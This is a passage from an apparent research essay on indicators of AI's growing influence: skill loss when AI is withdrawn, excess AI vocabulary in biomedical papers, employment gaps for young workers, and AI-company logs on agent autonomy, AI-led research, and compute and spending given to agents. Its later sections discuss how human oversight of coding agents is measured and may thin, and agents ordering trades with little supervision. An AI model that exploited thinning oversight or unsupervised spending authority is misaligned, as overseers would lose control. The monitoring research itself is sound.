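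*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes similar results elsewhere. High-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice and worse on a later unaided test, but a tutoring version that guided them largely prevented the harm. Programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. In the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's speed with AI overestimated their later unaided speed by 0.22 correct answers a minute, when those people averaged 3.42. A manager who looks only at assisted output could therefore miss a decline in skill.

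Most of these experiments give people AI and then remove it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT every day, mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The two-week group did not work significantly longer or shorter hours. They became slightly less lonely and met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

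This suggests that many regular users can manage without AI for two weeks, but it is weak evidence about the most dependent users. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone whose job relied on it would probably have refused. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 19% broke the rules at least once. The dropout rate was also higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%). Hours are a weak measure of work, because someone who spent the same time but finished half as much would show no change.

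The price could also be an indicator. Every year, researchers could ask a random sample of people how much they would want to be paid to go two weeks without AI, then carry out the deal with some of them so that the answers are honest. This would measure how much people expect to lose, including people who would never join a study for $40.

### Bans and outages

Sometimes a government or a technical fault takes the AI away from everyone, including people who would never volunteer to go without it. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of the month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared programmers' daily work in Italy with that in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. They used public records from over 36,000 accounts on the code-sharing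 site GitHub. If output changed in Italy but not in the other countries, the ban was the likely cause.

Experienced programmers' overall output hardly changed, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing reported problems. Less experienced programmers became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day during the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of software development, highlights one loss in these results, a noticeable fall in the number of issues programmers closed.

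The ban was a weak test of dependence even then, because ChatGPT was four months old, rival assistants and the coding tool GitHub Copilot still worked, and anyone could get around the block with a virtual private network. It shows almost nothing about programmers today, who have had years to build their work around far better systems. It is now useful as an early baseline for comparison with a later ban or outage.

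Outages are shorter but happen more often. A study presented in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) found that share trading volume fell significantly while ChatGPT was down, especially for companies that had just released news. Prices also moved less, which suggests that some investors had been using ChatGPT to interpret the news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, uses unexpected outages to study a different danger, that small investors who consult the same AI will make the same mistakes together. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit posts from an outage in December 2024 and finds both practical reliance and emotional attachment, although people who weren't bothered had little reason to post.

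Investors who expect ChatGPT back within the hour may wait to trade, so a fall in trading during an outage does not prove that they have lost skill. A monitor could still track whether the fall per hour of outage grows from year to year, as long as it also recorded how many people switched to another AI. Otherwise the figure would measure dependence on one company, and it would shrink as rivals became easier to use.

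Even a growing drop in performance when the AI is withdrawn has two possible causes. People may have become worse at working alone, or the AI may have become better, so that they lose more without it. Both causes increase dependence, but only the first means that people have lost an ability they once had. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors show that performance can drop without such a loss. Their detection rate was three percentage points lower after the AI was removed than with it, but still higher than before they had ever used it. To tell the two causes apart, a monitor has to compare people's unaided performance with their own past unaided performance.

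### How many unaided tests are enough?

Small losses of skill require a surprising number of tests. Suppose a hospital compares two periods and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If the true success rate is p in the first period and q in the second, each period needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

unaided examinations. As with CUSUM, halving the change roughly quadruples the number.

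Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial to detect a change from 30% to 35%, for which the formula gives about 1,370 examinations in each phase. They planned 688 for experienced doctors and 688 for inexperienced doctors, which was enough only with the two groups combined. The chance of detecting a five-point change in either group alone would have been about 50%. The experienced doctors performed over 1,000 examinations in each phase, which raised the chance for their group to about 75%. The Polish study had a similar chance of detecting a true fall of six points, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a fall of three.

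A hospital that tests continuously can use CUSUM instead of comparing two periods. Suppose its doctors normally find an adenoma in 28% of unaided examinations, and it accepts one false alarm every ten years on average. The approximations from the weekly-orders example then give the number of unaided examinations it needs each week to detect a sudden loss after about a year.

| Fall in detection rate | Examinations in each of two periods | Examinations a week for an alarm after about a year |
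|---|---|---|
| 28% to 18% | 270 | 2 |
| 28% to 23% | 1,190 | 7 |
| 28% to 25% | 3,390 | 20 |
| 28% to 26% | 7,730 | 45 |

A test every few months would therefore detect only a collapse in skill. To detect a loss of three percentage points, the hospital needs about 20 unaided examinations a week, for a total of about 1,000 before the alarm. The four Polish centres together performed about 50 a week after the AI arrived, so a group of hospitals could manage this, but no single doctor could. If the skill instead declined by one point a year, 20 examinations a week would raise the alarm after roughly three years, when the loss had reached about three points.

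The hospital would also need an accurate baseline from several thousand unaided examinations done before it introduced the AI. Few employers in any field have tested their staff that thoroughly.

Unaided examinations would also harm some patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If that difference applied here, 20 unaided examinations a week would leave about 80 more patients a year with an undetected adenoma. The hospital could avoid most of this harm by testing doctors on recorded examinations whose findings are already known. Recordings would also keep the difficulty constant from year to year, and choosing easier ones would reduce the number of tests needed. If doctors normally get 90% right, detecting a fall to 87% takes about ten tests a week instead of 20, because results near 90% vary less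 by chance. But a recording cannot test how well a doctor steers the camera, so some unaided examinations of real patients would still be necessary.

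## AI's mark on society-wide records: published writing and employment

Few employers tested their staff before AI arrived, but some records kept for other purposes go back decades. Libraries index millions of scientific abstracts, and payroll companies record who had a job each month. Researchers have found clear and large signs of AI in scientific writing. They have also found a growing employment gap among young workers, but economists still disagree about its cause.

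### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted the method statisticians used to estimate excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. The statisticians compared each country's deaths with the number expected from earlier years, and the researchers did the same with word use. They calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word, using 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

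They then needed a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if nobody had used AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they projected from 2021 and 2022. If p is the share of abstracts containing the word, then

expected share in 2024 = p(2022) + 2 × max(0, p(2022) − p(2021))

A word that rose from 10% of abstracts in 2021 to 11% in 2022 has an expected share of 13% in 2024. If a word was becoming rarer, its expected share stays at the 2022 level, which keeps the estimate of any excess cautious.

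The share of 2024 abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If AI caused the excess, at least 5.2% of abstracts must have gone through an AI system, because each abstract counts only once. The true share is probably higher, since AI can edit an abstract without adding "potential", and some authors who used AI would have included the word anyway.

Counting words as a group raises this lower bound. Kobak and colleagues found that the share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 fairly rare style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including "across", "additionally" and "crucial", the excess was 13.4 points. They averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

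The researchers also applied the method to earlier years, which shows how often it would have raised a false alarm. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. Covid then produced large excesses, but in words such as "pandemic" and "respiratory", which describe what a paper is about. The excess words of 2024 were almost all stylistic. "Delves", for example, appeared 28 times as often as expected, which a new disease would not explain. These results slightly overstate the method's reliability, because the researchers chose their thresholds after seeing the earlier years, but few indicators of AI's influence have been tested on earlier years at all.

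### The famous words became rarer

In March and April 2024, several papers named words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked how often these words appeared in the abstracts of 1.3 million papers posted between 2018 and 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share their work. The use of "delve" and "intricate" had been rising but began to fall in April 2024. The use of "significant", another word ChatGPT uses often, kept rising.

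Geng and Trotta think the publicity gave the first group of words a bad reputation, so authors removed them or asked the AI to avoid them. The timing favours this explanation over other researchers' suggestion that a new OpenAI model, GPT-4o, was responsible, because the decline began before GPT-4o came out in May. However, this is a single episode. The comparison with "significant" is less conclusive than it looks because, although the paper that named the word attracted less attention, the word is also so ordinary that an author might keep it even after reading the paper.

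Writers can easily avoid words known as signs of AI use. When Geng and Trotta asked a small OpenAI model to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", those words became much rarer but did not disappear. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that "underscore" had become the strongest marker of AI use in full papers, perhaps because it sounds more acceptable in academic prose than "delve".

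A monitor that tracked only "delve" would therefore have wrongly shown AI use falling from the spring of 2024. Software that judges one document at a time would not have corrected the mistake. Geng and Trotta tested a leading detector, Binoculars, and its average score for real abstracts did not change over the years. It also gave similar scores to abstracts before and after an AI had revised them.

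Researchers have begun to look at sentence patterns as well as single words. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies the rise of antithesis, the pairing of contrasting phrases, in papers about language technology. A sentence pattern is harder to remove than a word, but once it becomes notorious, authors can ask the AI to avoid it too.

### Nine papers in ten

The latest estimate uses many words together, including some too ordinary to seem suspicious. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) analysed 1.2 million full papers. They projected each word's share from the five years before 2023 and also tightened the lower bound.

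Their example is the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The simple method gives a lower bound of 17%. But a third of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained "these" anyway, so they could not add to the excess. Only the other 67% could, and at least 17 in every 67 of those must have gone through AI:

lower bound = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

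The bound is close to the true figure if nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one word from the chosen set. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore searched for the set that gave the highest reliable bound and used that bound as their estimate. In simulated data where they knew the true figure, the method came within two percentage points of it.

They also repeated the analysis on random 255-word passages, because an author has more chances to use AI in a longer text.

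| Part of the paper | Signs of AI anywhere in it, December 2025 | Signs of AI in a random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The estimate for full papers rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. A paper counts towards the 89% even if its authors used AI for only a few paragraphs, so the 40% estimate for random passages gives a better sense of how much of the text involved AI. The results are consistent with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing.

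These estimates depend heavily on the projected baseline. In countries where most people speak English as their first language, 92% of papers already contained at least one of the chosen words in 2022, and 96% did in 2025. If the share would have stayed at 92% without AI, the formula gives an estimate of 50%, and if it would have risen to 94%, the formula gives 33%. Holzwarth and colleagues report 37%. Their margin of error accounts for fluctuations in the use of these words before 2023, but not for a later change in how people write.

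People may already be picking up words that AI uses unusually often from reading its output, which would spread those words even in texts that no AI has touched. Kobak and colleagues could not separate this effect from direct use of AI, although they expected it to be smaller and slower. Speech offers a better test, since people usually talk without an AI editing their sentences. Both papers cite a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues as early evidence that AI is influencing spoken language. The evidence is still thin, and some talks and podcasts follow a script that AI may have helped to write.

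Word counts in published papers mainly measure adoption of AI, and many authors use it only to correct their English. A change in speech, such as people saying "delve" in conversation, would show that they had absorbed a habit from AI. That counts as influence, one of the four quantities that can drift, even if this instance is harmless.

### The gap among young workers

The best-known employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using an earlier study's ratings of how many of each job's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

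Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the firms rose by 6%. The young workers' shortfall came from reduced hiring, since departures did not increase.

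By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in 11 months. The published headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% make the growth look faster, but they mix two measures. The first two come from earlier versions of the study, which used a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now updates the results every month, which should make it easier to avoid mixing the measures.

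How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on real conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but showed no similar pattern in the second. This is some of the best evidence that AI contributed to the fall, because a general slump in office work would not obviously affect the two groups differently.

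### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

Critics offered other explanations, which Fortune (2026) lists as interest rates, overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, made the argument about interest rates. They point out that employment in exposed occupations began to fall months before ChatGPT appeared, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and had raised them by more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023. Firms that expect expensive credit and weak sales often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job.

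Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations hardly changed, going from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. They acknowledge that the sensitivity figures predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make physical goods, so they may not capture the effect on office work. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Higher rates may have started the decline, but they don't explain its last two years well.

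Education is harder to account for. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap to about nine points. The adjustment is right if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But it removes part of the real effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge universities teach. It is impossible to tell from the data which is true, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, which leaves hardly any comparable jobs.

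Young workers' employment also shifted substantially before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, their employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019, because the pandemic hurt office jobs less. That relative gain had disappeared by November 2022, and a further decline of about 17 points followed by June 2026. The relative decline was therefore about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so a test for a change in the trend would have found little change at November 2022.

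Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple recovery from the pandemic would have stopped when the gap returned to its old level. This is reasonable if the old level was normal, but two years is a short record for judging that. If the baseline drifts like the random walk in the weekly-orders example, the gap doesn't have to return to any particular level.

### How small a gap could these studies detect?

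The published margins of error can be used to estimate roughly how large a gap each study could detect. A study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap 2.8 times its standard error, at the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The last row of the table is based on the American Community Survey, a large yearly US Census Bureau survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to check their results.

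| Comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, ages 22–25 | Estimated gap | Gap it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll data to June 2026, no adjustment | 18 points | 10 points |
| Payroll data, adjusted for education | 9 points | 15 points |
| Payroll data, adjusted for education, interest rates and remote work | 8 points | 16 points |
| Census survey, 2022 to 2024 | 2 points | 5 points |

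After adjustment for education, the payroll data could easily miss a true gap of nine points, even with millions of workers, because the study compares only about 600 occupations, and their employment rises and falls for hundreds of reasons unrelated to AI. These figures also leave out the pandemic swing, so the data could miss even larger gaps.

For 2022 to 2024, the census survey puts the gap between 5.5 points in the same direction as the payroll result and 1.1 points in the opposite direction, while the payroll data show 13 points. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They disagree most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Without the weights, the survey's gap grows to about five points, still well short of 13. ADP's customers are larger than the average firm,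 and some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms that the payroll data don't cover. The 19% shortfall is therefore not a reliable figure for the whole country.

Other studies measure different outcomes, which explains some of their disagreement. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates from the university courses most exposed to AI were five percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop lowers the earnings figure without counting as unemployed. EIG, an American think tank, found in 2025 that unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points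 among the most exposed workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by more among the least exposed.

### The Yale tracker

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured how the mix of occupations across the whole workforce had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's launch. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the jobs most at risk should make up a shrinking share of employment, but the researchers reported broad stability in an article for Brookings.

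Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix of US jobs was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this difference began before AI was widely used. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* likewise describes only a modest effect on employment, in line with earlier transitions such as computers and the internet.

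The main measure is a dissimilarity index, which is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier mix. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. If 3% of all workers moved from office jobs to care work and nothing else changed, the index would be three percentage points.

This index could easily miss what the payroll study found. In the payroll data, people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of all workers, and 57% of them started in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among the young workers in those two groups comes to about 1% of the workforce at most. The same shortfall nationwide could raise the index by about one point, or by less if older workers filled the jobs.

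Survey noise would hide much of even that. Two surveys, each covering 50,000 workers in 100 equally large occupations, would differ by about 2.5 points on average even if the workforce hadn't changed, because every random error counts as a change. If there were one point of real change, with 40 occupations shrinking slightly and 60 growing, the average reading would rise by only about 0.13 points, because random errors cancel many of the small real changes. Pooling several months of data would reduce the noise, but the index would still be much better at detecting a mass movement between occupations than a hiring freeze for one age group.

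The two projects' findings therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no sign of widespread job losses. The Yale result is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but only weak evidence about a slow change that begins with the youngest workers. According to a separate review for Brookings, the research as a whole is inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups are premature. The cause does seem unsettled, but a gap that has grown for more than three years already justifies closer monitoring.

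### Why the writing was easier to read

In the seven years before Covid, no word in the biomedical abstracts rose more than one percentage point above its projection. The employment gap moved 13 points in each direction before ChatGPT. A two-point excess in a common word is therefore unusual, but a ten-point gap among young workers could be normal variation.

Some features of writing change over time, so the choice of measure mattered. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. The typical paper grew from about 2,700 words in the 1980s to almost 11,000 in 2026, and the passive voice became roughly half as common. Word choice stayed stable for much longer. Using sentence structure or length as the indicator would have meant working with a shifting baseline in writing too.

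The change in word counts also had a known starting date and few rival explanations. Researchers could end the baseline at ChatGPT's release, and nothing else that happened in 2023 would make scientists in dozens of countries start using "delve" more often. Employers, by contrast, were dealing with higher interest rates, remote work and the end of a hiring boom at almost the same time. Slow drift in AI's influence will often have no known starting date, so the people looking for it will have to choose which years to use as a baseline.

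Holzwarth and colleagues projected a baseline three years ahead from five years of data, and they warn that this method becomes less reliable as more time passes since ChatGPT's release. By 2030 nobody will know how often scientists would have written "these" without AI. One remedy is to collect new writing every year from people working under supervision without AI, as students do in an exam hall. These samples would show whether human vocabulary itself had changed. Employment data has no equivalent sample unaffected by AI. Researchers can compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but firms choose whether to adopt it, and a firm that was already about to cut its staff may be the most eager to do so.

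Published writing shows AI's influence more clearly than employment does, but it is less closely related to the concern behind *Gradual Disempowerment*. Word counts respond to AI within months because AI chooses the words, but a researcher who has it correct the grammar adds as much to the count as one who lets it write the conclusions. Employment is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since people lose bargaining power when nobody needs their work. However, many other forces also affect employment, and neither record shows which decisions people have handed over to AI.

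## Work, permissions and money handed to AI agents

The logs of companies that supply AI agents measure autonomy more directly than word counts or payrolls do. When a programmer lets an agent run without approving each command, the supplier can see how long the agent worked, which permissions it had and when the programmer stepped in. But the companies choose what to count and what to publish.

### Forty-five minutes without a person

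Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public study of these logs. It mainly covers Claude Code, a programming agent that can edit files and run commands. Anthropic times each *turn*, which starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and this barely changed during the study. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

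Such an extreme percentile depends heavily on who uses the product. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic suggests as one reason for the fall. As an illustration, suppose turn lengths have a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes, and their logarithms follow a bell curve. If new users then double the number of turns but add no long ones, the 99.9th percentile drops to about 34 minutes, even though existing users work as before. The earlier rise could also have come from very few people, because on the same kind of curve, turns of over 45 minutes only had to go from about one in 6,400 to one in 1,000.

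A second measure is how often users let an agent act without asking permission. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. The share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. This gradual rise resembles the software firm that lets an agent correct typing errors, then small bugs, then whole features.

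But the comparison is between different people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 by mid-February took about five sessions a day. People who use the agent that much may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic could check this by following the same users over time.

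The overall rate of automatic approval would be a worse indicator because, like the rate of worrying conversations with Claude, it depends on the mix of users. If many new users joined, the rate would fall even if nobody became more cautious.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving every step. This is plausible for software, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

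However, Anthropic also treats a fall in interventions as good news. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Each interpretation is reasonable on its own, but if a rise and a fall both count as good news, the indicator can't warn of a problem. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of them, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Planting faults, as in Krueger's test of human overseers, would show whether users still step in when Claude makes a mistake.

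Anthropic knows less about agents that its customers build. It sampled almost a million of these agents' individual actions, but could not reliably link them into sessions. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. Anthropic also notes that these figures may miss some human review, because a customer may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

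### Better models, harder tasks or more trust?

Technical improvements alone could explain why turns lengthened smoothly, since users take time to learn what a new model can do and Anthropic changes the product every day. This weakens Anthropic's argument that better models cannot fully explain the longer turns because the length would then have jumped with each new model. A better model can also shorten turns by finishing the same job faster.

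Harder tasks are another possible cause. An earlier study of Anthropic's own staff, which OwnYourAI reposted, compared 200,000 transcripts from February and August 2025. Claude's longest run of consecutive actions in a transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, while the average task complexity score rose from 3.2 to 3.8.

Skill in giving instructions may matter too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). A decline in people's share of the planning would be a more worrying sign of disempowerment than another doubling of the longest turns, because an expert who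 gives one good instruction and waits an hour has still chosen the goal.

Anthropic could separate these causes with records it already has and a few experiments. Giving every new model the same tasks under the same settings would show how much the models themselves affect turn length. Comparing users with the same experience and similar tasks, month by month, would come closer to measuring trust. The answer affects what could stop the drift. Anthropic believes its models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, agents' autonomy could keep rising for some time even if nobody released another model.

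### AI-led research at three companies

AI companies also use agents to build AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this work AI does. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. Staff sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader rated the work on a scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It rated over 90% of the work at the level of collaboration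 or higher, but none as fully autonomous.

At least 64% of the work was therefore collaborative without being AI-led. If a slightly more generous grader moved one in ten of those cases up a level, the index would gain more than six points without any change at Anthropic. The Loss of Control Observatory has the same weakness because so many of its incidents only just qualify. Having each new grader rate a fixed set of old cases would help both. People should also grade a random sample, since Claude both does the work and grades it. The list of tasks will need updating, like the basket of goods in a price index, because work that nobody did in July 2026 may become common later.

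OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, covers how often coding agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates by type of work ranged from 25% (writing the code that serves models to users) to 79% (monitoring training runs).

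The September edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded and that OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the October figure also leaves out such tasks, and they made up a third of all tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

A success rate is also a poor measure of how much work agents do overall. Suppose researchers give agents a tenth of their tasks and the agents finish 46% of those without help, or about 5% of all the work. A year later the researchers hand over half of their tasks, including harder ones, and the agents finish 40% without help. The success rate has fallen, but agents now do 20% of the work.

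In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's position may not be settled, however. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

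| Company | What the figure covers | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model-development work of all kinds | AI led under 1% in February and 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents | Agents finished 23% unaided in March and 46% in October |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes | About 12% needed no human steering or contribution |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because the same lab could score 26% on Anthropic's measure, 46% on OpenAI's and 12% on Google DeepMind's in the same month. To compare the companies, an outside group would have to randomly sample work from each one and have the same people grade all of it.

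### Why a high share need not mean a large speed-up

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. AI's help with the other tasks would increase this speedup, while waiting for computing power would reduce it. Google DeepMind's report is therefore compatible with heavy use of AI.

Estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity depend greatly on the assumptions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considered what an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic would imply. If programming took up half of researchers' time before AI, a standard economic formula makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as productive (METR, 2026). This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when an agent can write a thousand lines in minutes.

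Asking staff is no more reliable. In May 2026, METR judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR has also found that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions about AI's effects accurately. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher outside Anthropic disputes the company's fourfold productivity figure for one of its models and guesses that the true figure is about 1.55 times.

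Experiments would be better, but people's growing use of AI makes them harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, METR estimated that AI cut returning developers' time by 18%, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The true benefit could be much larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may be those that gain most from AI.

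### Computing power and money

OpenAI's records of computing use show how quickly people can hand resources to agents. In late March 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of agent computing a day, according to Tunguz (2026). By mid-August the figure was over $600, and in OpenAI's November report it was $2,400, about 170 times the March level. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users use up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI values this computing at the prices outside customers pay, so a price cut would lower these figures even if agents did the same amount of work.

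The company also counts running time. By mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. This ratio has no upper limit, which is useful in a long-term indicator, but an hour of running time can involve very different amounts of work. An agent that watches a training run around the clock adds three workdays each day, even if it only reports that nothing has gone wrong.

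These figures show what people spend on agents, but they don't measure resource control, which is what agents can spend or direct themselves. A researcher, for example, may use $2,400 of computing in a day and still choose every experiment personally. OpenAI's count of how many agents run at once comes closer to measuring control because it includes *subagents*, which other agents start. If OpenAI published the share of computing that subagents used, outsiders could see how much of the total no person had directly requested.

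The trend also depends on which total is measured. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used to train and test Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Anyone tracking Astra alone would have seen a sharp drop and missed that researchers had moved most of that computing power to other models.

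Anthropic also publishes how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research, with figures for one week in July 2026. It warns that the safety share understates its safety effort, because safety work often needs less computing power. This series could show a change in the company's priorities, but people again decide the split.

Money is harder to track. Anthropic found that some customers' agents order cryptocurrency trades with little apparent supervision, but it cannot tell whether those trades take place, and some may be simulations. The measures Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not cover how much an agent may pay without approval, how many accounts it can use or how much money it moves. A bank sees every payment from a customer's account, but it may not be able to tell an agent's purchases from a person's unless the customer identifies the agent.

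A firm could fill much of this gap from its own financial records. Besides the unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, it could record each month the largest single payment its agents may make without approval and the balance in the accounts they can reach. Both are worth tracking separately because they can rise long before spending does. An agent with a £1 million limit that buys £200 of printer paper a month barely affects total spending, but its owner has already given it the authority to spend far more. A monitor who watched only for large payments would not notice that authority until the agent used it.

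### What an outsider can check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside companies. Measuring the permissions and money given to AI agents also requires inside evidence, but outsiders can check a few related data series.

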